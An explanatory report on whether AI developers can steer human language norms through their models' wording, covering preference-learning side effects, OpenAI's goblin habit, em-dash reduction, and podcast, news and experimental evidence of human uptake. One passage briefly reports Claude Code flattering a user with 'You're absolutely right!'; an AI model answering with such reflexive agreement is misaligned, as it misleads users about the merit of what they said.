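# Can AI developers steer the norms of language once model-written text feeds back into training data?

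## The path from a model's wording to human usage and back into training data

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train them on very large quantities of text that people have published. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot built on such a model, on 30 November 2022. People now read text from these models, paste it into their own documents and sometimes pick up its vocabulary, and some of what they publish becomes training data for later models. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) describes a chain that runs from current language to future training data, then to model output, and finally to what people read and hear. A company that decides how its model writes therefore has some influence over how people write. It is much less clear whether the company could steer a language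 toward chosen norms and keep it there.

### One word around the loop

"Meticulous" is an AI-favoured word, meaning that models use it much more often than people do in comparable text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models edit thousands of human texts and scored each word by how much more common it became in the edited versions. "Meticulous" ranked in the top 1% of about 3,500 words.

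A model's wording starts with a corpus, a large collection of text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer has the model predict each next word of the corpus and adjusts it when it predicts badly. After pretraining, the model should use "meticulous" about as often as the word appears in its corpus. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's manner and conduct. People write example answers for the model to imitate. In preference learning, human or automated judges also compare answers, and the developer rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer.

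People who judge a model's answers can lead it to use "meticulous" more often without having any opinion about the word. If they tend to prefer answers that sound polished, and polished answers contain the word more often than plain ones, rewarding polish also makes the word more frequent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that neither the design of the models nor their training data explains such overuse, and that learning from human feedback probably does. If so, the overuse follows from the developer's choice of which answers to reward.

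A researcher asks a chatbot to tidy an abstract, and the reply describes her sampling as "meticulous". She may paste the sentence and publish it, or she may discard it and use the word herself in a blog post a month later. Only the blog post is uptake, meaning a person's own use of wording that she met in model output. Pasting doesn't change her habits. Both put the same word on a web page, though, and readers often can't tell from the page which one happened. Anderson and colleagues call this "human-authorship indeterminacy". To get around it, they compared unscripted podcast talk from before and after 2022, since nobody can paste into a live conversation.

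A crawler, a program that copies public pages in bulk, then collects the page. Unless a filter removes it, a developer adds it to the next corpus, quite possibly at a different company from the one whose model wrote the sentence. If enough such pages get through, the next model uses "meticulous" more often after pretraining than the last one did. Its developer can still make the word more or less frequent in post-training, as OpenAI did with "delve", which later versions used less often than humans do.

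The developer acts directly on this path only when it chooses the training corpus, sets the rewards, and releases the model. Users decide which of the model's text to keep and publish, and the web also contains text from other developers' models.

A model's wording also need not return to training data. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, uses a dashed line to mark this return as a possible later step, because people can pick up words from a chatbot whether or not their own text ever reaches another model. Keeping a model's wording out of training data is harder. Yakura and colleagues point out that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for that data, since people who have absorbed a model's wording reproduce it without the model's help. A developer could remove every model-written page from its corpus and still collect that wording from a blog post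 written by a person.

### Usage and norms

Usage is what people write and say, and researchers measure it as frequencies in large collections of text or speech. A norm is a shared expectation about how one should write, speak or act. The two often agree, which makes them easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account in which norms depend on two beliefs, that other people will behave in a certain way and that they think one ought to. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they believed about others, so the regularity alone does not make it a norm.

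Linguists have measured the gap between how people speak and how they say they speak. Trudgill's *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich* reports figures that William Labov had collected in New York, where pronouncing the "r" after a vowel carried prestige. Of the speakers who mostly dropped it even in formal speech, 62% said that they normally pronounced it. Labov thought they heard themselves in terms of the norm they were aiming at. In Norwich, Trudgill found that many men erred the other way. For the vowel in "road", 54% of them claimed a less prestigious pronunciation than the one they used, and 12% a more prestigious one. Yet Norwich speakers readily criticized their own speech to the interviewer ("I talk horrible"). The percentages are rough, because only about thirty people took the test and one or a few words stood in for each vowel. Still,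 they suggest that people in a town can profess one norm while many of them follow another.

Word counts are therefore weak evidence about norms. Use of "meticulous" could rise whether people admire the word, have not noticed it, or are slightly embarrassed by it.

Some norms govern wording, including spelling, vocabulary, punctuation and constructions, such as whether to write "showcase" or "show". Broader social norms govern what is polite, fair or acceptable to say, such as whether a refusal calls for an apology. Some disputes clearly involve both. The American feminist campaign against sexist language, for example, was about the standing of women as much as the choice of pronoun. Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could spread from models to people the same way words do. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because, as Han points out, convergence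 in language cannot demonstrate convergence of thought. Anyone claiming the latter has to measure judgement or reasoning directly.

### What counts as steering

Steering means changing human usage in a chosen direction, at scale, so that the change lasts. Cases that meet only one or two of these conditions are easy to find, but they don't count as steering.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives the clearest example of people adopting wording that researchers chose for a model. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, for instance "mug" and never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's variant 58% of the time and the other variant 23% of the time. However, the experiment tested the effect only in these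 recruits and within a single session.

In the podcasts that the same researchers studied, "boast", "showcase" and "meticulous" became more common after ChatGPT's release and have remained so. The change is fairly widespread, at least among English-speaking podcasters on science and technology, but no one chose it. The researchers describe the model's vocabulary as an emergent product of its training, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from podcasters saying "boast". "Delve" also spread widely without anyone choosing it, but its use then fell back. A newspaper that keeps a word out of its own pages for fifty years has made a deliberate and lasting choice, but it has almost no effect on wider usage if its readers keep using the word.

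To meet the definition, a developer must also have caused the change in usage. Many AI-favoured words were already becoming more common before 2022, as Anderson and colleagues note, so a developer who promoted one of them would see its use rise even if the promotion had no effect. Yakura and colleagues address this by building a "synthetic control" for each word: a weighted mix of words that models do not favour, whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the word and its control after the release. The method is less able to separate causes that arrive together. OpenAI's models began to use "delve" less at about the time the public began to recognise it as a chatbot's word, and either change could have contributed to the fall in human use.

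Persistence is the condition with the least evidence about models. A lasting change should at least outlive the model version that started it. GPT-3.5, the version behind the early word shifts, dominated the market for only about 18 months. The podcast data end in April 2026, less than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Speakers select, and models change what they meet

An older theory of how languages change offers one explanation for why a chosen direction is so hard to combine with the rest. *Competition and Selection in Language Evolution* (Mufwene, 2002) treats a language as a population of idiolects, the slightly different ways in which individuals speak. Each learner assembles an idiolect from features of other people's speech, which Mufwene calls the feature pool by analogy with the gene pool. The pool holds rival variants, such as "bucket" and "pail", or two ways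 of pronouncing "neither". These variants compete only in the sense that they coexist with unequal weight. Speakers select among them, mostly without noticing, and their selections depend on whom they talk to, how often they meet each variant, and whom they want to be associated with. The language changes when many speakers make the same selections. In *The Ecology of the Language Evolution*, Mufwene calls linguistic change inadvertent and says that evolution has no goal.

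Han applied this account to language models in 2026. In Han's view, a model differs from an individual speaker because it combines the usage of a whole population, changes the proportions in training, and returns the result to a great many people. Speakers still select among variants, but from a different mix. Han writes the chance that a speaker meets variant *f* as P(*f* | *E*), where *E* is everything that shapes that speaker's exposure, and adds *M* for the model to get P(*f* | *E*, *M*).

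Han leaves the relation schematic. The simplest way to fill it in is a weighted average:

P(*f* | *E*, *M*) = (1 − *m*) × *h* + *m* × *g*

Here *h* is the variant's share in human text, *g* its share in model text, and *m* the fraction of a person's reading that models wrote. As an invented example, suppose that people write "meticulous" 5% of the time where "careful" would also do, that a model writes it 30% of the time, and that a fifth of what someone reads is model-written. The reader then meets "meticulous" in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of cases, double the rate in human text, even if no one has changed how they write. A developer sets *g* for its own model and can raise *m* by winning users, but it does not set *h* or directly control how readers respond to the extra exposure.

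At that last step, a variant may spread and become established because nobody remarks on it, spread until people hear it as machine-like and drop it, or be kept out from the start by existing habits. Han derives testable predictions, two of which bear closely on developers. The first is that when a new version of a model changes how often it uses a word, human usage should follow after a lag, and change more among people with more exposure. If this doesn't happen, there is little basis for saying that developers can steer usage. The second is that, among words that models favour equally, those the public comes to recognise as AI-like should be more likely to stall or reverse. If so, a developer who promotes a word too heavily may lead people to avoid it. A third prediction is that a favoured word can spread while its rivals survive and overall variety holds steady, so spread need not bring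 homogenisation, a fall in the variety of wording across a population. So far the evidence supports some of these links, chiefly that model output differs from human text and that people pick up individual words from it.

### Language planning

Mufwene mentions only in passing the attempts of academies to influence everyday speech, which he calls typically unsuccessful. Such attempts are a form of language planning, in which an authority or a movement deliberately tries to change how a community uses language. The linguist Einar Haugen introduced the term in the late 1950s and used it broadly. TermCoord's *Terminology and Attitudes towards Language* (2017) quotes him as including anything from proposing a new word to proposing a new language. Robert Cooper, who reviewed a dozen earlier definitions in 1989, settled on "deliberate efforts to influence the behavior of others" in how they learn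 a language, what form it takes and what they use it for. Wingard, in *Language Planning and Social Change by Robert L. Cooper*, counts it a strength that this definition does not limit planning to official bodies. It therefore covers a technology company that deliberately tries to change how people use language, but not changes that result accidentally from preference learning.

Linguists usually divide language planning into three kinds. Corpus planning covers a language's form, including its spelling, script, vocabulary and style. "Corpus" here means the language itself, not training data. Status planning determines what a language is used for, such as which one the courts use. Acquisition planning organises how a language is taught, as Ethiopia's mass literacy campaign did. A developer who wanted people to write differently would mainly be doing corpus planning.

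The record of language planning is relevant to developers because it contains finished cases, some of them generations old, in which someone with wide influence and a definite aim tried to change usage and either succeeded or failed. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) also connects standardization to training data, arguing that the idea of a standard language, together with universal schooling and mass literacy, produced the quantity of fairly uniform text that statistical models need. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) observes that the dispute over who decides what counts as correct has moved to a new setting.

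Chatbots differ from language academies in two ways that limit the comparison. First, an academy publishes a rule and depends on teachers, printers and officials to pass it on, whereas a chatbot talks to each user directly, drawing on the same underlying distribution of words each time. Yakura and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hub with spokes, closer to early broadcasting than to the networks of the internet era. In their simulation of people copying their neighbours, a committed source at the hub shifted usage far more than an equally committed speaker at a random position could, though the simulation did not measure ChatGPT's own influence. Second, people can resent an academy's ruling because they know about it, but a chatbot's influence can go unnoticed. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, only 15 of the 496 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

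The other difference is that a model writes the text itself. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, contrasts models with the printing press and the spell-checker, which stored, spread or corrected what people wrote, and concludes that technology has become a driver of language change in its own right. Han insists that people still do the selecting. The two claims are largely compatible because they apply to different things. Han is right about speech, since a word enters a person's speech only if that person takes it up. But a pasted paragraph adds all its words to the stock of published text, whether or not its nominal author would have chosen them, and developers draw the next corpus from that stock.

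## How training sets a model's wording and how precisely developers control it

A developer's training determines how often its model uses a variant (*g* in the weighted average above), but the developer seldom makes a deliberate choice about that variant. Most AI-favoured words seem to be by-products of rewards for something else. Developers have become good at removing such habits once people complain, but they are much worse at predicting which habits a new model will have.

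### How a reward raises a word nobody chose

In preference learning, the developer usually uses judges' picks between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as the judges would. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. (A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the picks.) The reward model can end up giving higher scores for a word that appeared alongside whatever made the winning answers better, as with "meticulous" and polish. The language model then uses that word on subjects the judges never saw.

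Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for both parts of this process, the change in the model and the judges' preferences. For the first, they used Llama 3.2 because Meta publishes both a base version, which has had only pretraining, and a tuned one. They gave each version the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest. The base model used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 124.9 times. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, though the lower figure rests on one or two occurrences. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves. The cause therefore lies after pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show at which stage, since the tuned model had also learned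 from example answers and had safety training.

In the second part, the researchers had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They threw out any version containing a notorious word such as "delve" and scored the rest by how heavily each used the words that tuning had promoted. They kept 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but far apart in score. To judge the pairs, they recruited 400 people in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire their raters there. They excluded nearly half of these people, mainly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and preferred the version with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

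That margin is small, and its statistical significance depends on the test. A chi-square test, which treats all the ratings as independent, gives p < 0.01. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, and the researchers' own regression, which allows for this, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", raters chose it just 46.6% of the time, perhaps because people had started to notice the word.

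If the preference is real, it is large enough to matter. In the standard model of such choices, a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between their rewards. A 52.4% preference corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.096. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight *β*, and the ideal result of training under both pressures is:

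new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(*d*/*β*)

The odds rise 2.6-fold with *β* at 0.1, a common setting, and more than a hundredfold with *β* at 0.02. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a preference too slight to notice in any one comparison can still become an obvious habit in the model's writing.

### Separating later training from pretraining

Some overuse has nothing to do with judges. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, devised two measures to tell the cases apart without a hand-picked list of words. They ran the same kind of continuation test on 42,000 abstracts with the base and tuned versions of six open model families. From each text they took a window of 50 words and recorded whether a given word occurred in it. The first measure, the Lexical Alignment Score, is the share of a model's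 windows that contain the word minus the share of human windows that do. The second, the Triangulated Preference Shift, estimates how much of the excess arose after pretraining. With *H*, *B* and *I* for the shares in human, base-model and tuned-model windows:

shift = min(*I* − *H*, *I* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*)

Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows. The shift is min(10, 8) − 2 = 6 percentage points. If the word occurred in 18% of base windows instead, the shift would be min(10, 2) − 8 = −6 points, because most of the excess over the human rate was there before tuning.

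"Suggest" and "furthermore" show why the second measure is useful. On average, tuned models use both more than humans do, by 9.3 and 7.7 points. Base models also overuse "suggest", by 9.6 points, so its overuse comes from pretraining. "Furthermore" has a shift of 7.5 points, so nearly all of its overuse comes from training after pretraining, and "crucial" is similar. Tuning brought models' overall wording closer to human wording in five of the six families, but it moved their use of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs further away in four. Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift cannot separate the effect of preference learning from the effects of the other later stages. Outsiders also cannot apply it to ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published a base version of its models since GPT-4.

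Rewards can also distort prose when they aren't based on human taste. In September 2026, an engineer at Anthropic explained why its Claude models' writing had got worse after Claude Opus 4.6. Later versions had much more training in mathematics, code and writing technical explanations for other AI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). Some of the rewards favoured text that a model could follow, and the result was too dense for people. The engineer's remedy was to increase the reward for short, readable explanations, with larger increases for models that train on more mathematics and code.

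### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company discovered an accidental habit in ChatGPT's wording and found its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and staff began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its metaphors asked staff to include them in the count. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

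The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and staff found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly eighty times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

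Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Presumably, mentioning a goblin is an easy way to sound playful, and the reward did not distinguish the intended style from this one easy way of showing it.

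People who had never selected Nerdy also got responses mentioning goblins, even though the company had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions. As mentions rose under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. All the personalities run on the same underlying model, so what it learns in one can appear in another.

Reusing model answers as training data probably made the problem worse. Developers often train later models on a model's own answers, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. OpenAI staff searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not measure how much this reuse contributed. It is a small version of the loop from model output to training data, and it occurred within one company, without the text passing through the public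 web.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired Nerdy, removed the reward that had encouraged creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, so the habit persisted. The model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, staff added a written instruction not to mention them, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

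### The em dash

OpenAI apparently increased its models' use of em dashes on purpose, whereas the goblins were an accident. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has acknowledged that it did this in response to users' preferences. Readers later began to treat em dashes as a sign of machine writing, and many users wanted them gone.

Telling a model not to use em dashes did not always stop it from using them. Freeburg had twelve models write essays of about a thousand words on everyday topics. With no instruction about style, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17. In a second test, telling the models not to use any em dashes cut GPT-4.1's rate from 11.5 to 3.9 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 8.5 to zero.

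Freeburg argues that models pick up the em dash from markdown, the simple formatting code used in much of the web's technical text, and that later training strengthens or suppresses the habit. The evidence for the markdown claim is weak. It includes a base Llama model that produced four em dashes in 8,186 words. The evidence for the effect of later training is stronger, because developers who train on broadly similar text end up with models that use the dash at very different rates.

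Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that in November 2025 Altman announced ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if a user's custom instructions told it to, a request it had previously ignored. Custom instructions are text that the system adds to the start of every conversation. They can conflict with habits from training, and the em dash habit had been stronger than the instruction. The fix seems to have given the instruction more influence without changing the habit, so users who had not asked for fewer dashes would have seen no difference.

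Later models use fewer em dashes by default. GPT-5.4 used 1.4 per thousand words in Freeburg's test. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared articles by nine models with 10,000 human articles on the same topics and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 per thousand words, close to the human rate, and that its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. In chat answers on Arena, a site where people compare models, the rate fell from 15.2 to 0.8 per thousand, according to *AI写作特征减少* (IT之家, 2026). The rate depends heavily on the kind of text, but it fell in both.

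If the aim was to write like a person, both companies overshot. Other changes accompanied the drop in dashes. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) gives figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for another model, Claude Fable 5.2, which went from 6.4 em dashes per answer to about one in every twenty answers. Its answers were also 43% shorter than the previous version's, and its ranking for information density fell from the 100th percentile to the 55th. In head-to-head comparisons, it had an estimated 25% chance of being the more natural of the two. Anthropic has not explained which change in training removed the dashes, so it is impossible to say whether that change also caused the others.

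### New models, new favourites

Druck, who works for the marketing agency Graphite, calls a word, phrase or pattern a "tell" if it meets a minimum frequency and appears at least twice as often in a model's writing as in the human articles. The nine models had nearly 13,000 tells in total, 65% of which each appeared in only one model family. Tells also change quickly within a family. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models shared only 45% of the tells found in either. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

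The October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found a similar replacement of phrases in Claude. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. These counts are limited because each model worked from one fixed prompt. The human articles also all predate ChatGPT, so a phrase that has become fashionable since then could be mistaken for a sign of AI writing.

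Academic prose shows the same turnover. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and generate titles for them. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", but they often used "via" and "beyond" in titles. Almost every model used "furthermore" often, but GPT-5 nano did not.

Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, describes what usually happens to a phrase in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users notice it, someone files a bug report, a website starts tracking it, someone prints it on a mug, and the next model stops using it. In July 2025, for example, someone reported that Claude Code had replied "You're absolutely right!" to a user who had only typed "Yes please."

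Changes in wording from one model to the next make language harder to steer. A word that is common in one model's output but not in its successor's has perhaps a year to reach people through that developer. To sustain its influence, the company would have to keep the same preference across versions while nearly everything else about training changed. Nothing in these comparisons suggests that any company has tried to do so.

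### Comparing the levers

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, tried several ways of controlling one construction, the correction that rejects a plain term for a grander one, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." In Italian, human writers used it about 12 times per 10,000 words in argument and 14 times in speeches. Three Claude models used it 57 times in argument and 40 times in speeches. A one-line instruction to avoid it lowered the models' rates to 17 and 11, roughly the human rates.

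Training was harder to control precisely. Boggia first gave a small open model 570 pairs of answers, each with a preferred plain version. The model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but its use of the construction rose from 60 to 69 times per 10,000 words. Training by imitation on 797 plain examples worked far better but overcorrected, cutting the rate from 75 to 1.7. This training was stored in a detachable add-on, so Boggia could reduce its strength, but no setting suited every genre. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative writing was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. But the rate in speeches had already fallen to zero at half strength, and in promotional text it rose from 68.5 to 96 at one-quarter strength. These figures are rough because the tests used only a few prompts per genre and the automatic detector makes many mistakes.

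The failed attempt is surprising given the goblin case, where a reward unintentionally caused a large change in a model's use of a word. The difference may just be scale, since 570 pairs is very little data. Either way, a reward can strongly affect a model's wording and still be hard to aim at a particular phrase.

| Lever | Precision | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Low, because it scores whole answers | Can promote unrelated wording and spread to other settings | Lasts as long as the model, or longer if developers reuse its answers |
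| Training examples | High for a single construction, but prone to overshoot | Can remove good uses along with bad ones | Lasts as long as the model or add-on |
| Data filtering | Exact for listed words, no effect on others | Can remove legitimate uses, such as real frogs | Starts with the next training run and needs repeating |
| System prompt | Can name one word, though models differ in obedience | Can become outdated when the model changes | Lasts until the developer edits it, in that product only |
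| User settings | As for a system prompt | Affect only that user | Last until the user changes them |

A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers can change it quickly but have to keep updating it. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared two versions of Claude's system prompt. The Fable 5 version included lengthy instructions to write prose and avoid bullet points in reports and explanations. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut most of these instructions and allowed lists wherever they help with clarity, but kept a rule against bullet points when Claude declines a task. Breunig takes the changes as a sign that developers have to adapt prompts to the quirks of each new model.

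Jadhav thinks only a new model can change a model's own phrases. This seems right about the model's underlying tendency, since goblins reappear in its text once a user deletes the instruction against them. But it is too strong a claim about what readers see, because a single line had a large effect in Boggia's and Freeburg's tests. Steering depends on what readers see, and the default matters most. User settings do little to help a developer steer in a particular direction, because each person can choose a different one.

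### Known habits and the next one

Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the rate of em dashes fell by 99%, while the number of tells fell by 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. Druck told Franzen he suspects that developers test for the best-known habits and train against them. That would explain the difference, because developers can only test for a habit that somebody has noticed. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in November 2025 only because one researcher had happened to come across some.

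Automatic screening helps, but it has important gaps. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that their measures respond mainly to common words and may miss a rare word whose use has multiplied. "Goblin" is one such word. A ratio, such as the percentage increase that Juzek and Ward used, is better at catching rare words but also produces false alarms. It put "radar" among their twenty largest increases because a few of the abstracts happened to be about radar. Developers can also use either method only on a trained model, which already has the habit.

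An earlier warning would have to come from the reward. The audit that exposed the Nerdy reward compared scores for answers with and without a particular word, and in principle a developer could run that comparison for every word during training. OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing model behaviour. It would still be hard to pick out the few preferences that matter. The only sign beforehand may be a preference of 52.4%, and some 4,000 human ratings were barely enough to detect one that size. Whether the effect then grows 2.6-fold or a hundredfold depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then on which answers the company reuses.

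## Whether people take up the wording of models

The words that models use unusually often change from one version to the next, so a developer can influence usage only if people pick words up fairly quickly and then keep them. Published text is a poor guide to whether they do, because it can include sentences pasted from a model. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) cites a rise of more than 1,500% in the use of "delve" across major scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, but pasted sentences could account for the whole increase.

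Unscripted speech and experiments in which people have to find their own words are better tests. Both suggest that people take up some AI-favoured words, but the rise of "delve" in speech was a small fraction of its rise in print.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues started from 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017 and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. They trained a classifier on human judgements of hesitations, repetitions and filler words, and used it to remove scripted conversations. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. For each word, they recorded the share of each month's episodes that contained it.

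For each word's synthetic control, the researchers drew on a pool of 100 neutral "donor" words. They excluded close synonyms, because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. The control's frequency in month *t* is a weighted average of the donors' frequencies:

control(*t*) = *w*₁ × *y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *y*₂(*t*) + …

The weights *w* cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researchers chose them to track the word's frequency over the six years before ChatGPT's release, then kept them fixed. As an invented example, suppose a control gives 60% of the weight to one donor and 40% to another. If these donors later occur in 1.0% and 2.5% of episodes, the control is 1.6%. A word that occurs in 2.3% of episodes is then 44% above its control.

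In science and technology podcasts, the gap for "delve" averaged 44% over months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). To check whether the method produces such gaps by itself, the researchers ran it on each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None showed a gap as large.

The size of the rise depended on the field. "Delve" was 32% above its control in education podcasts and 31% above it in business podcasts, although the education figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The word was 9% above its control in a sample not selected by category, and 7% below it in sports podcasts. This pattern is roughly consistent with people picking up more of the wording of models when they read more model-written text, but the researchers did not measure how much any podcaster had read.

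The result for "delve" could have been a fluke, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. Of the 36 that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls and 8 fell. The estimates clearly excluded zero for 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls. One of the clear falls was "underscore", which ChatGPT overused more than any other word except "delve". On average, the growth rate of the 36 words increased by about 7% a year relative to their controls. The researchers also report that the median word peaked about 50% above its control, but a peak overstates the usual gap.

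The researchers tested whether these words were gaining ground independently of ChatGPT by moving the supposed starting date to each of 28 earlier months. The average acceleration almost vanished. It appeared only when the period under study reached ChatGPT's actual launch. Something else that began at the same time and favoured the same words could still be responsible, but it is hard to think of a candidate. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the donor words, in which case the estimates would measure only how much more ChatGPT's preferred words gained than neutral words did.

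Anderson and colleagues studied a much smaller sample of speech, 22 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to ChatGPT, 20 occurred in the transcripts. Fourteen of these were more frequent in 2023 to 2025 than before 2022, five of them significantly, and six were less frequent, two of them significantly. As a group, the 20 words became significantly more frequent, whereas 87 synonyms did not.

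The results for individual words are fragile. "Delve" rose 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but that is roughly 31 uses before and 50 after, and the rise isn't statistically significant. "Boast" more than doubled, from about 9 uses to about 23. The mix of speakers also changed. For each podcast, the researchers took the same number of episodes from each period, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer, and his show's share of all the words grew from about a fifth to nearly a third. "Align" may have risen because his guests and others were discussing AI alignment. Pooling 2023 to 2025 also averages the rise of "delve" with its later fall, which could be why the researchers found so little. They leave open whether AI caused the overall increase.

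The two groups agree on the direction of the effect and that it is modest. Both also found that some words models heavily favour did not spread in speech. "Realm" and "crucial" fell significantly in the smaller collection, as "underscore" did in the larger one. A model's preference for a word evidently makes people more likely to take it up but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What one conversation can do

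The picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues removes most doubts about cause. Each of the 496 players encountered nine of 18 synonym pairs, such as "fix" and "repair" or "glossy" and "shiny", and the researchers randomly chose which word of each pair the chatbot used. Because of this random assignment, an earlier trend in English could not explain why players would prefer "mug" only when the chatbot said "mug".

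During the game, the players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time, a difference of 44 percentage points. In the later test without the chatbot, the difference was still about 36 points. Finally, the researchers asked the players which of the two words they would rather use for each of nine pictures, and they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. So the players had not been repeating themselves just for the sake of the game.

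However, the conditions were unusually favourable for picking up the chatbot's words. Each word came up four times within a few minutes, and players had to pay attention to it to find the right picture. Everybody already knew both words, and neither was prestigious or embarrassing to use. The players also described the last pictures for an imagined future partner in the same game, which may have encouraged them to keep using the game's vocabulary. Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts until the next day.

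### News and academic writing

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for similar changes in news writing. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. He then checked how often the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most in each language occurred in news from 2023 and 2024.

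They had become more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. The average change was +15.1%, against −4.5% for words that the model used about as often as journalists did. Changes ranged from +88.9% in Romanian and +70.8% in German to −29.9% in Japanese and −33.2% in Persian. English rose by 25.5%. All of these changes, including the falls, are statistically significant, but with samples this large almost any change would be. The mix of news sites in the collection also varies from year to year, which is a more serious problem. Juzek cannot correct for this, because the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. The average also drops to 9.9% with 50 words per language instead of 20. The overall direction is believable, but the figure for any single language could be badly off.

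Verbs for "emphasise", "stress" or "highlight" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek suggests that a preference learned mainly from English feedback may carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages. If so, one company's training reward could favour the same idea in dozens of languages at once, whereas a language academy usually has authority over only one. Models from different companies don't all overuse the same words to the same degree, though. The ranking of overused English words for GPT-4.1 mini correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with the one for Google's Gemini.

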